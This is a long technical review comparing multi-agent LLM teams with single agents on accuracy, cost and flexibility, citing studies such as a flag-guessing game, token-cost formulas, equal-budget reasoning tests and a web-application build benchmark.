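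A role label such as "shipping expert" gives its agent no information about shipping, but it may still be useful here because it tells the other agents whom to ask about deliveries. Pappu and colleagues included a hidden-profile exercise about electing a student body president, in which each of four agents knew things about one candidate that the other agents didn't. When teams weren't told who knew what, their error was 66.0% higher than the expert baseline. When the prompt identified each agent's special knowledge, the excess fell to 17.3%. Both figures have a standard error of around 17 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

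### Why copies of one model repeat one another's mistakes

A vote among several agents helps most when their mistakes are independent. Suppose that three agents each answer 70% of questions correctly. If they err independently, at least two of them are correct with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

If the agents always make the same mistakes, a majority of any number of copies is correct 70% of the time, the same as one agent.

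Copies of one model start from the same learned numbers. When they also have similar instructions and context, they are likely to produce similar text, including the same errors. Anthropic gives several examples from its experiments:

- In an early version of the game-building test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their separate line of work the identical name, "mvp-game-loop".
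- In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When each agent in a group had to create something impressive, over half wrote either a ray tracer, which is a program that draws realistic images by following rays of light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

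Duplicate story titles are harmless, but the same tendency can overload a shared system. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. The agents were soon sending automatic requests many times per second, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. One agent doing this would have been a nuisance, but the problem was worse because many did it at once.

These examples come from Anthropic's own models, and the company expects agents outside its tests to differ more because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. Even copies of one model can come to behave differently when their contexts differ. When Anthropic had 45 agents with identical prompts look for security flaws in 15 software projects, the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Nobody had assigned them roles, and each agent's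 specialisation came from its own work and its exchanges with the others on a shared forum.

Discussion can make an error that agents share worse. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes debates between agents that share a moderate preference for one of two options. When the setting that controls randomness is low, the agents reach near-complete agreement within a few rounds, so a slight bias in one model becomes the group's firm conclusion. In the paper's mathematical model, mixing different language models makes this shift more gradual.

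A group can also agree by accident. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied naming games, in which agents with no initial preference have to agree on a label. Each agent treats what it hears as evidence, so one arbitrary choice influences the next and the group drifts towards agreement. A unanimous vote among copies of a model is therefore poor evidence that the answer is correct, even if the copies have different job titles.

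### Mixing models in the Flag Game

If copies of one model share their mistakes, a team of different models should have an advantage. Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) tested this in *Flag Game*, at Harvard University and NTT Research, a laboratory of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT. A program picks one of 28 national flags made of stripes and triangles. Each agent sees only a rectangle covering about a sixteenth of the flag and has to name the country. A plain red patch could belong to many flags, while a particular combination of colours might appear in only one.

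To test mixed teams, Pavlova and Tanaka had eight agents guess in rounds, with each agent seeing all the others' current guesses and reasons in every round. They varied the number of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from none to eight and ran the rest on the older GPT-4o. The most accurate teams contained both models.

The two models were about equally accurate alone, but they made different mistakes. GPT-4o's wrong answers were usually countries whose flags matched the visible patch, while GPT-5.4 more often named a country whose flag didn't. When the patch was ambiguous and others reported a country that didn't match it, GPT-5.4 tended to look for another country that did, while GPT-4o tended to choose between its own answer and the reported one. Pavlova and Tanaka suggest that these tendencies complement each other, though they didn't isolate this as the cause of the gain.

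Their results also show why it can be hard to say which model is the expert. When agents exchanged messages in pairs with no manager, a team of GPT-4o agents did better than a team of GPT-5.4 agents, but the GPT-5.4 team did better when everyone saw all the guesses. In another version, a manager that never saw the flag gave the final answer from the other agents' reports. GPT-5.4 managers were right 57% of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48%. *What a flag game teaches us about building better agent teams* (Engelland, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, the better manager, was the weaker model at reading the image. This makes sense because the manager's job is to compare reports. Giving that job to a different model changes the result in a way that giving the same model a new job title probably would not.

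Even good evidence had little effect if it reached the group late. Pavlova and Tanaka gave a patch that reliably identified Germany's flag to one agent at a time in a team of eight whose members talked in pairs. The team's accuracy had been 25%. Giving the patch to one of the six agents whose own patches were uninformative raised accuracy by 13 to 75 percentage points, depending on the agent. The improvement was largest when the patch went to the agent whose messages could reach the others soonest. Each figure comes from a single game, so the ranking of the other agents is unreliable, but the range is striking because the information was the same every time.

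Accuracy also depended on the instructions. When all agents could see one another's guesses, accuracy was 54% if they were told to rely mostly on their own patch and 81% if they were told to treat the others' guesses as strong evidence. In pairwise conversations, too much trust made results worse, because agents passed on errors they had heard from a single partner. So advice to defer more might have helped the survival teams, but it isn't safe for every team.

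With GPT-4o agents talking in pairs, accuracy was highest at 16 agents and then fell as the team grew towards 128. More agents bring in more good evidence, but also more misleading evidence. If a share $a$ of all patches points convincingly to the wrong country, the chance that none of $N$ agents has such a patch is

$$(1-a)^N$$

For $a = 0.16$, this is about 50% with four agents, 6% with 16 and practically zero with 64. An agent whose patch seems to show Peru's flag keeps saying Peru, however many others say France. Small teams sometimes agreed on a wrong country, as four-agent teams did in roughly 30% of games. Teams of 128 never did, but more than half of their games ended in a split between countries.

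The evidence for mixing models is encouraging but narrow. It comes from a guessing game, using two models from the same company and 30 games for each mixture. The paper plots the gain but does not state its size. NTT Research's press release *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026) presents this result as a general finding that diverse teams outperform uniform ones.

Pappu and colleagues' results show why that goes too far. On Humanity's Last Exam, the other models correctly answered many questions that the best model missed, but the team did no better than the best model alone when no expert was named. A mixed team needs a way to recognise the right answer when one of its members has it. For a program, that could be a set of tests the code has to pass, and for a factual question it could be a source another agent can look up.

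## Cost: what a team buys for the same money

Instead of paying for extra agents, a developer could spend the same money on giving a single agent a stronger model, longer reasoning or several attempts at the same task. A fair comparison would therefore give the team and the single agent equal budgets, but many studies compare the team with a single agent that costs far less to run.

### What a run costs

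Companies that sell access to models charge separately for three kinds of tokens. Fresh input is text that the model is reading for the first time. Cached input is text that it read on an earlier call, such as the start of a long conversation, and companies sell it at a discount because they can reuse part of the earlier computation. Output is everything the model writes, including its reasoning. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, add up these charges for each role in a team. Written out for every call, the cost of a run is

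$$C = \sum_{a}\sum_{j}\left(p^{\text{in}}_a F_{aj} + p^{\text{cache}}_a H_{aj} + p^{\text{out}}_a O_{aj}\right)$$

Here $a$ stands for an agent and $j$ for one of its calls. $F$, $H$ and $O$ are the numbers of fresh, cached and output tokens in that call, and each $p$ is a price per token for the agent's model. Prices vary widely between models. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5.00 per million input tokens and $25.00 per million output tokens, while MiniMax-M2.7 cost $0.40 and $1.60.

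Most of the tokens in a long run are context repeated from earlier calls. Suppose an agent starts the village hall's booking page with 15,000 tokens of instructions and specification. It makes 40 calls, and each adds 1,000 tokens to its context, 400 written by the agent and 600 from its tools. The table uses the prices of Claude Opus 4.6 and assumes that cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input.

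| Kind of token | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 54,000 | $0.27 |
| Cached input | 1,326,000 | $0.66 |
| Output | 16,000 | $0.40 |

The re-sent text makes up half the bill of $1.33 even at a 90% discount. Without the discount, the input alone would cost $6.90.

If four subagents split these 40 calls evenly and each starts from the same 15,000 tokens, together they read 780,000 tokens instead of 1.38 million, because each context stays shorter. But subagents often need calls that a single agent doesn't, for example to open files that another agent has already read. At 16 calls each, they read 1.44 million tokens, not counting the orchestrator's calls. Whether a team saves tokens, as it did at Mount Sinai, or uses several times as many, as in Anthropic's research system, depends on how much it shortens the contexts and how many calls it adds.

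### More agents or more attempts

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many independent attempts a single agent could make with the tokens that a debate uses. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, in which each agent reads only the others' latest answers, the number is

$$k = KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. If prompts and answers are equally long, $r$ is 0.5, and a two-round debate among five agents costs as much as $10 + 20 \times 0.5 = 20$ attempts.

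Comparing a debate with one attempt can therefore be very misleading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covers 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a five-agent debate 71.5%, and a majority vote over five attempts 74.7%. The vote used the debaters' first-round answers, before they had read one another's, so it necessarily cost less than the debate. The extra attempts raised accuracy, and the discussion then lowered it by about three points.

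A simple model shows how discussion can do this. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer corrects it with probability $u$, and an agent with a right answer abandons it with probability $v$. If a share $p$ of the agents start out right, the expected change in that share is

$$(1-p)\,u - p\,v$$

With $u = 0.3$ and $v = 0.1$, the change is negative whenever $p$ is above 0.75. Agents that start at 80% drop to 78% after one round, although each is three times as likely to correct a mistake as to make a new one. In a real debate these probabilities would depend on how many of the other agents are right, so the model gives only the direction of the effect.

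Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for comparing a team of agents with a single agent. If the team does better, this counts as a benefit of working together only when the single agent used at least as many resources. If the single agent does at least as well with no more resources than the team, there is no such benefit. Any other result is inconclusive.

An audit of nine published studies found teams 4.2 percentage points less accurate, on average, than single agents that had several attempts or a matched budget. Teams did worse in eight of the nine. The studies matched teams and single agents on different things, from tokens to the number of attempts, so the exact average means little. Majority voting also works only when separate attempts can give the same answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. No two attempts at a booking page are identical, so a single agent would need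 another call that reads all the attempts and picks one or combines them.

### Why messages can't add information

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. The two Stanford researchers use the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which processing a signal can't increase what it reveals about its source. Their argument needs these symbols:

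- $Y$ is the correct answer.
- $C$ is the full context of the single agent, including its reasoning so far.
- $M$ is the set of messages that agents in a team pass on. They make it from the context, so $M = g(C)$, where the process $g$ may involve chance.
- $I(Y;C)$ is the mutual information between $Y$ and $C$, the amount by which knowing $C$ reduces uncertainty about the answer.
- $P_e(C)$ is the lowest error rate that any method of guessing $Y$ from $C$ could reach.

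$M$ depends on the answer only through $C$, so the theorem gives

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

To get from information to errors, Tran and Kiela take any method of guessing the answer from the messages. Somebody who has the full context can generate the messages just as the team would and then apply the same method, and will make the same errors at the same rate. The best method based on $C$ is therefore at least as good as the best one based on $M$:

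$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

Suppose the village hall's specification is equally likely to forbid or allow double bookings, and $Y$ is the rule that applies. An agent that reads the specification knows the rule, so $I(Y;C)$ is one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Now suppose the planner leaves the rule out of one task list in five, regardless of which rule applies. The task list then carries only 0.8 bits about $Y$. An engineer who sees only the task list has to guess in a fifth of cases and gets half of those wrong, which raises the error rate from zero to 10%.

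### Where the argument stops applying

The inequality applies to ideal predictors, and a language model isn't one. Tran and Kiela present it as an argument about agents with equal token budgets, but it doesn't include a budget. A single agent could always imitate the team's steps, but that would also use tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result for agents that all receive the same evidence, and concedes that it doesn't settle which arrangement is more accurate with the same number of tokens. A language model can get better answers from the same evidence by computing for longer. Exchanging messages is one way to do that, but experiments are needed to show whether it is a good way.

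The bound also no longer holds when a message contains something that wasn't in $C$. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the same inequality to successive rounds of debate and finds that information about the evidence can't grow from one round to the next unless the agents consult the evidence again. A tester with a browser brings in new facts, but so would a single agent with the same browser. New information favours a team only when no single agent can have all of it, for instance because only one agent has access to the hall's payment records. The agents must then share what they know, which agents often failed to do in Anthropic's hidden-profile tests.

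The third gap matters most in practice because models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela account for this by replacing $C$ with $\tilde{C}$, a degraded version representing what the model effectively takes in. The theorem still gives $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, but it doesn't establish whether $\tilde{C}$ or $M$ contains more information about $Y$. A short, clean message may help the next agent more than a long context that it reads badly.

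Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this into a trade-off with a calculable result. In their model, a job succeeds only if every step does, and a step is more likely to fail when the context is longer. Starting a fresh agent shortens the context, but each handoff loses something. The chance of success is

$$S = \exp\Big(-\sum_t g(c_t) - nh\Big)$$

where $c_t$ is the length of the context at step $t$, $g$ measures the risk of failure at that length, $n$ is the number of handoffs and $h$ is the loss at each one.

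In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary for the next agent takes 300. They set $g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c$ and $h = 0.02$, so a handoff cuts the chance of success by about 2%. These values are plausible guesses rather than measurements. With 20 transactions, one agent succeeds 57% of the time, and four agents that take five transactions each succeed 71% of the time. With only six transactions, the single agent does slightly better than a team, at 92% against 91%.

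Anchan and Sen then tested the idea on a real ledger task. They measured how one model's errors rose with context and how much was lost in a handoff, and used both measurements to predict that five-step agents would overtake a single agent at a depth of 10 transactions. The divided system outperformed the single agent at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested no depth below 20, so the predicted crossover at 10 remains untested, and the evidence covers only one task and one model.

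The agents in that system have no professions, and one agent that regularly summarised its own history would get much the same benefit. Results also depend heavily on how well someone divides the work. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which repeated attempts by one model beat six automatically designed teams on almost every test, often for less than a tenth of the cost. But on one task with a lot of context, a division of the work designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

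### Five team designs with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their argument with four models: Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The questions came from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and needed several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a particular film. From MuSiQue they took only questions with four links. The agents had no tools. They compared a single agent with five team designs:

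- In the sequential team, a planner breaks the question into steps, one agent after another works on a step, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- In the subtask team, the planner looks for independent parts, and agents work on them in parallel.
- In the parallel-roles team, a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver all receive the full question, and an aggregator combines their work.
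- In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and a judge chooses.
- In the ensemble, several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

Each arrangement had the same total budget for thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning, so four parallel roles sharing a budget of 1,000 tokens got 250 each. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and both collections.

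| Thinking budget | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
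| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the first row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. In every other row the single agent has the highest average. Adding a sceptic and a fact extractor gave no advantage over letting one agent reason for longer.

At 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead over parallel roles shrinks to 0.3 points, but the budget is an upper limit and the single agent uses far less. On FRAMES with that limit, a single Qwen3 agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and scored 26.3%, while the parallel roles used 4,850 and scored 27.1%. The teams partly caught up by using more tokens. The budget also excludes prompts and messages, so the teams' disadvantage in money would be larger than the table suggests.

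Tran and Kiela write that the single agent was either the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget above 100 tokens, but their own results for Gemini 2.5 Pro contradict this. On FRAMES at 500 tokens, the single agent scored 60.0%, with a 95% interval of 57.8% to 60.8%. The sequential team and the debate both scored 66.0%, and their intervals, which start at 64.0% and 63.2%, don't overlap with the single agent's. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, the debate scored 45.8% and the single agent 42.8%, again with intervals that don't overlap. The printed interval for that debate, 46.1% to 47.7%, excludes the debate's own score, which suggests that the intervals are only a rough guide. A second version of the single agent, prompted to do more analysis first, also trailed in both cases.

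The MuSiQue result doesn't show a benefit from debating, because the debate used about 6,600 thinking tokens and the single agent 1,500, by Google's count. The FRAMES result is harder to dismiss, because by the same count the debate used only 315 tokens and the single agent 494. But in the visible thinking text that Gemini returns, the debate produced nearly twice as much as the single agent. Tran and Kiela consider neither measure reliable, so it is unclear which used more computation. In any case, a larger budget removed the difference. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored 68.0% and the sequential team 67.0%.

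Results are similar with later models. With no limit on thinking, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.1% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 48.9% as a sequential team. But the single agent and the team fail on different questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. On the questions that only the team solved, it had usually considered more possible people and places. On those that only the single agent solved, the team had tended to drift off topic and lose track of the question's conditions.

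Tran and Kiela tested the prediction about badly used context by damaging the context given to Qwen3 on MuSiQue, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With the context intact, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential team 22.9%. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still led, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the team led, 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the words also put the team ahead, by about one point, but deleting 70% of the words or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not.

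This supports the prediction less directly than it seems to. According to the appendix, the researchers damaged the model's own written reasoning just before it answered and left the question intact. The model's situation was therefore closer to that of an agent working from garbled notes than to that of one working through a long, messy document. A team may cope better with garbled notes because its members pass on short results instead of their reasoning.

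### Fifty web applications

The test closest to the village hall's job is *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (October 2026) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Vals AI had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 build 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Other agents then clicked through each application in a browser to check it, and its score is the share of checks it passed. Each model worked both alone and as the lead of a team with up to five subagents at once. Each also ran at medium and maximum effort, a setting for how much a model reasons.

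| Model and effort | Score: single → team | Cost per application: single → team | Typical time in minutes: single → team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | $1.22 → $3.07 | 12 → 12 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | $4.82 → $8.54 | 38 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | $4.08 → $9.10 | 20 → 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | $23.77 → $122 | 75 → 174 |

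The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant. If the team made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 200 such tests. The result is still convincing after allowing for the four comparisons.

That gain cost $1.85 per application, or about 25 cents per point. Raising a single Sol agent from medium to maximum effort added 11.4 points for $3.60, or about 32 cents per point. The team was slightly cheaper per point, but maximum effort raised the score more. The difference in cost per point is far from certain, because the 95% interval for the team's gain runs from 2.3 to 12.4 points, which corresponds to a cost of about 80 to 15 cents per point.

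The comparison also doesn't show that dividing the work caused the gain, because the team cost two and a half times as much as the single agent it beat. A straight line between Sol's two single-agent results puts a single agent at about 83.5% for the team's price of $3.07, only 1.4 points below the team. An effort setting between medium and maximum, which Vals AI didn't test, might score above that line, because each increase in effort usually improves the score by less than the one before. The team had a clearer advantage in time, finishing in 12 minutes while the maximum-effort agent took 38.

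For the other three pairs, a team was poor value. At maximum effort, Sol's team added 1.4 points at $2.66 per point and Opus's added 3.4 points at about $29 per point, and chance could explain both gains. At medium effort, Opus's team cost $5 more than a single agent and scored slightly lower. Changing the model helped more than forming a team. A single Opus agent at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, which was better and cheaper than Sol at maximum effort, whether alone or in a team. On other work, Opus can cost more than Sol. In Vals AI's *Vals Index*, a ranking of models, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68.7% at $24.77 per test, and the newer GPT-6.2 Sol scores 65.1% at $3.18.

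Most of the extra spending went on re-sent context, as in the cost formula. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and its lead agent read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent. Sol's lead handed out the parts within minutes and tested the result itself, while Opus's lead usually wrote down how the parts should fit together before sending out builders and testers in successive waves. This explains why Opus's teams were slower than its single agents.

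Each setup ran only once. The statistical test accounts for luck in individual runs, but the intervals are still wide. For Opus at maximum effort, the true effect of using a team could range from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Repeating the runs would narrow that range.

### Paying for a strong model only where it matters

All of Vals AI's teams used one model throughout. Jiang and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, studied how much a developer can save by mixing models. Their benchmark, AgentCARD (June 2026), divides each job between a planner, which writes a list of steps, and an executor, which carries them out with tools. They ran all 16 planner-executor pairings of four commercial models in five fields, and others that included open models on rented hardware.

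The saving is possible because the two roles use very different numbers of tokens. In one run on financial documents, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task, while the executor read 239,071 because it reread its growing history after every tool call. Across all the pairs, the executor typically cost about six times as much as the planner. A developer can therefore use an expensive planner and still save most of the money with a cheap executor, provided that the executor is good enough at using tools.

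| Field | Mixed team: planner → executor | Score and cost per task | Team with one model | Its cost compared with the mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tool use | GPT-5.4 → MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4%, $0.042 | GLM-5.1, 72.4% | about 2 times |
| Clinical records | GPT-5.4 → GLM-5.1 | 93.3%, $0.011 | Claude Opus 4.6, 93.3% | about 6 times |
| Olympiad mathematics | Claude Opus 4.6 → Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6%, $0.108 | Claude Opus 4.6, 80.2% | 12 times |
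| Software repairs | GPT-5.4 → MiniMax-M2.7 | 76.2%, $0.021 | GPT-5.4, 68.2% | higher |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that mixed teams match the best one-model team at 1.4 to 12 times lower cost. The factor of 12 comes from mathematics, where the mixed team cost $0.108 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles cost $1.283, although elsewhere the paper gives a saving of about five times for the same two teams. To get the factor of 12, they also assume that the rented hardware works on 1,000 tasks at once. They estimate that the open model is 1.9 times as expensive to run when it handles one task at a time.

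Which model gets which role matters as much as the choice of models. On software repairs, a team with GPT-5.4 planning for MiniMax-M2.7 scored 76.2%, and swapping the roles lowered the score to 48.1%. The first team scored 8 points higher than the best one-model team at a matched cost. The paper also reports a gain of up to 44 points from mixing models, but this comes from a weak comparison with a blend of two one-model teams that has the same average cost. One of those teams, with MiniMax-M2.7 in both roles, scored only 20.2%.

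To find the role that most needs a strong model, Jiang and colleagues take a weak and a strong model and test all four ways of filling the two roles. These are the scores on financial documents for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters:

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| Strong planner | 20.0% | 57.3% |

The value of a better planner could depend on which executor it works with, so they average over both cases. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. If $a_{SW}$ is the score with a strong planner and a weak executor, and the other letters work the same way, the planner's value is

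$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SW} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{WS}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(-8.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-2.7) = -5.7$$

The same calculation for the executor gives $+34.3$. The two values add up to 28.6 points, the whole gain from replacing both models. On these documents a developer should pay for the better executor and keep the small planner, which did slightly better than the large one. On clinical records the planner matters more, contributing 29.0 points compared with 3.0 for the executor, because the hard part there is choosing the right request to make. On software repairs both roles mattered with commercial models, but only the planner mattered with the two sizes of Qwen3.5.

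The method needs four teams per field instead of 16, but its answer applies only to the models tested. Some differences in score are also hard to explain by skill. On general tool use, Claude Opus 4.6 as executor scored 79.1% with plans from GLM-5.1 and 35.4% with plans from GPT-5.4. Picking the best of many such pairs by score is likely to overstate its performance. Jiang and colleagues checked for this by using half of the tasks to choose a team and the other half to score it. In four of the five fields, they picked the team that was best overall.

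The study didn't include a single agent that plans and executes in one context. Its results therefore show how to make a planner and an executor cheaper, but not whether a developer should separate the two. A single MiniMax-M2.7 agent would avoid the handoff and the cost of GPT-5.4, but the study doesn't show how far the score would fall.

In a smaller test on general tool use, Jiang and colleagues added a verifier that checks the plan before the executor starts. With GLM-5.1 planning, GPT-5.4 verifying and MiniMax-M2.7 executing, the team scored 83.8% at $0.039 per task, a higher score at a slightly lower cost than the best pair. Swapping the planner and verifier models lowered the score to 75.3%. When one model filled all three roles, scores were between 68.7% and 72.4%, about the same as with two roles. The verifier was worth its cost only when its model was better at planning than the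 planner's model.

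## Flexibility: new tasks, changing plans and replaceable parts

Flexibility includes both changing the plan when new information turns up during a job and replacing a part between jobs. A fixed sequence of roles can make parts easier to replace but the plan harder to change, though people often treat these two kinds of flexibility as one.

Suppose the village hall's specification requires the booking page to use the hall's existing online calendar. The planner agent turns this into a task list, and the engineer agent starts work. Halfway through, the engineer finds that other programs can read the calendar but can't add anything to it. The page will have to keep its own record of bookings, so the task list, the confirmation email and the tests all need to change.

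A single agent can rewrite its plan at that point, because it still has the specification and its reasons for using the calendar. In the fixed sequence, the planner has finished and the engineer has been told to complete the task list, so the engineer may store new bookings in a separate file. Every task then looks complete, but the caretaker keeps adding bookings to the old calendar, and two groups can be booked for the same hour. A developer can prevent this by letting the engineer send the problem back to the planner. That adds two handoffs, and the planner learns only as much about the calendar as the engineer writes down.

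A late discovery wastes more work when agents work in parallel. If five agents start on five parts of the page at once and one finds the problem after ten minutes, the team has done 50 minutes of work, some of it based on the wrong plan. A single agent that began with the calendar would have done only ten minutes of work by then.

The fixed sequence still has an advantage between jobs, because the agreed format of the task list lets a developer change the planner without changing the other agents. But the format also limits what the agents can pass to each other, so it may have no place for an unexpected fact about the calendar. In a human team, an engineer can phone the planner whatever the procedure says, but if she is replaced, the team loses what she knew and never wrote down.

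### Jobs that divide and jobs that don't

The broadest comparison of team designs is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). An earlier version, which Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* summarises, covered 180 combinations of test, model and design. The latest version covers 260, with six tests and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

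- In an independent team, three agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, three agents discuss the job with one another for three rounds and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its subagents can also exchange some messages directly.

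The table gives average success rates. The last column shows how far the worst and best teams were from the single agent, as a percentage of its score.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst to best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | −11% to +6% |
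| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | −19% to +2% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −70% to −39% |

The financial questions were easy to split among subagents. One could look at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator could combine their findings. The single agent went through these sources one after another and didn't examine any of them in depth.

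In the Minecraft test, each action changes what the agent can do next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup took only one step, and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's job was necessary.

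Kim and colleagues say that all designs had the same average budget of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they report that the single agent had 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as the centralised team, at almost the same overall success rate. By that count, the team must have used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation may therefore explain some of the gain in finance, and would make the losses in Minecraft look worse.

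Developers can't reliably use the paper's complexity score, which runs from 0 to 1, to predict whether a job divides well. Finance scores 0.407 and Minecraft 0.419, yet the two tests had opposite results. The score also partly reflects how badly teams had done on the test, so it isn't an independent prediction. Listing the steps and checking which ones need another's result is probably a better guide.

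### How errors spread

Errors spread differently in the four kinds of team. Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent teams can't have failed 17 times as often as the single agent, because it already failed 53.4% of the tasks.

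Independent teams had a failure rate of 63.0%, 1.18 times the single agent's, while centralised teams failed 53.7%, practically the same as the single agent. The paper gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for this ratio, which doesn't quite match its averages. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the designs, error amplification had no clear effect of its own on success.

The traces suggest that an orchestrator helps because it reads the subagents' reports side by side, so it can notice that the booking page uses local time while the email uses universal time. Agents in centralised teams left out an earlier fact they needed in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% in independent teams and 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Extra channels also brought new faults. Misread messages, clashing assignments and similar failures occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised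 ones.

The poor result for independent teams is weak evidence about repeated attempts in general, because their aggregator only joined the outputs together. A majority vote could have discarded a mistake that only one agent made.

### Can a rule pick the best design?

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts success from the model, the test and the design. Two of its terms concern the number of agents $n$ and the single agent's success rate $P$:

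$$0.040\,\log(1+n) - 0.236\,P\,\log(1+n)$$

The equation uses standardised values rather than raw percentages. Adding agents raises the predicted score only while $P$ is below $0.040/0.236 \approx 0.17$, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. The resulting rule is to try a team when a single agent succeeds less than 45% of the time. But this threshold is much less exact than it appears, because the 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

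The full equation correctly predicted the best of the five designs for 87% of the combinations that the researchers had held back, against 20% for a random choice, but those combinations came from the same six tests. The researchers also tried three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, on the web research test. The equation predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three and score 56%. Hybrid teams scored between 39% and 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team did better with each model.

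The 45% rule did better than the equation here. All three single agents scored 45% or less, and the best team beat them by 3 to 14 points. That gain looks larger than it should because the best of four teams was chosen after the scores were known.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on jobs that require an agent to adapt. A model played customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, who revealed their problems over several turns. In the team, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a database agent made the changes and a policy adviser interpreted the company's rules. All three agents ran on the same model as the single agent.

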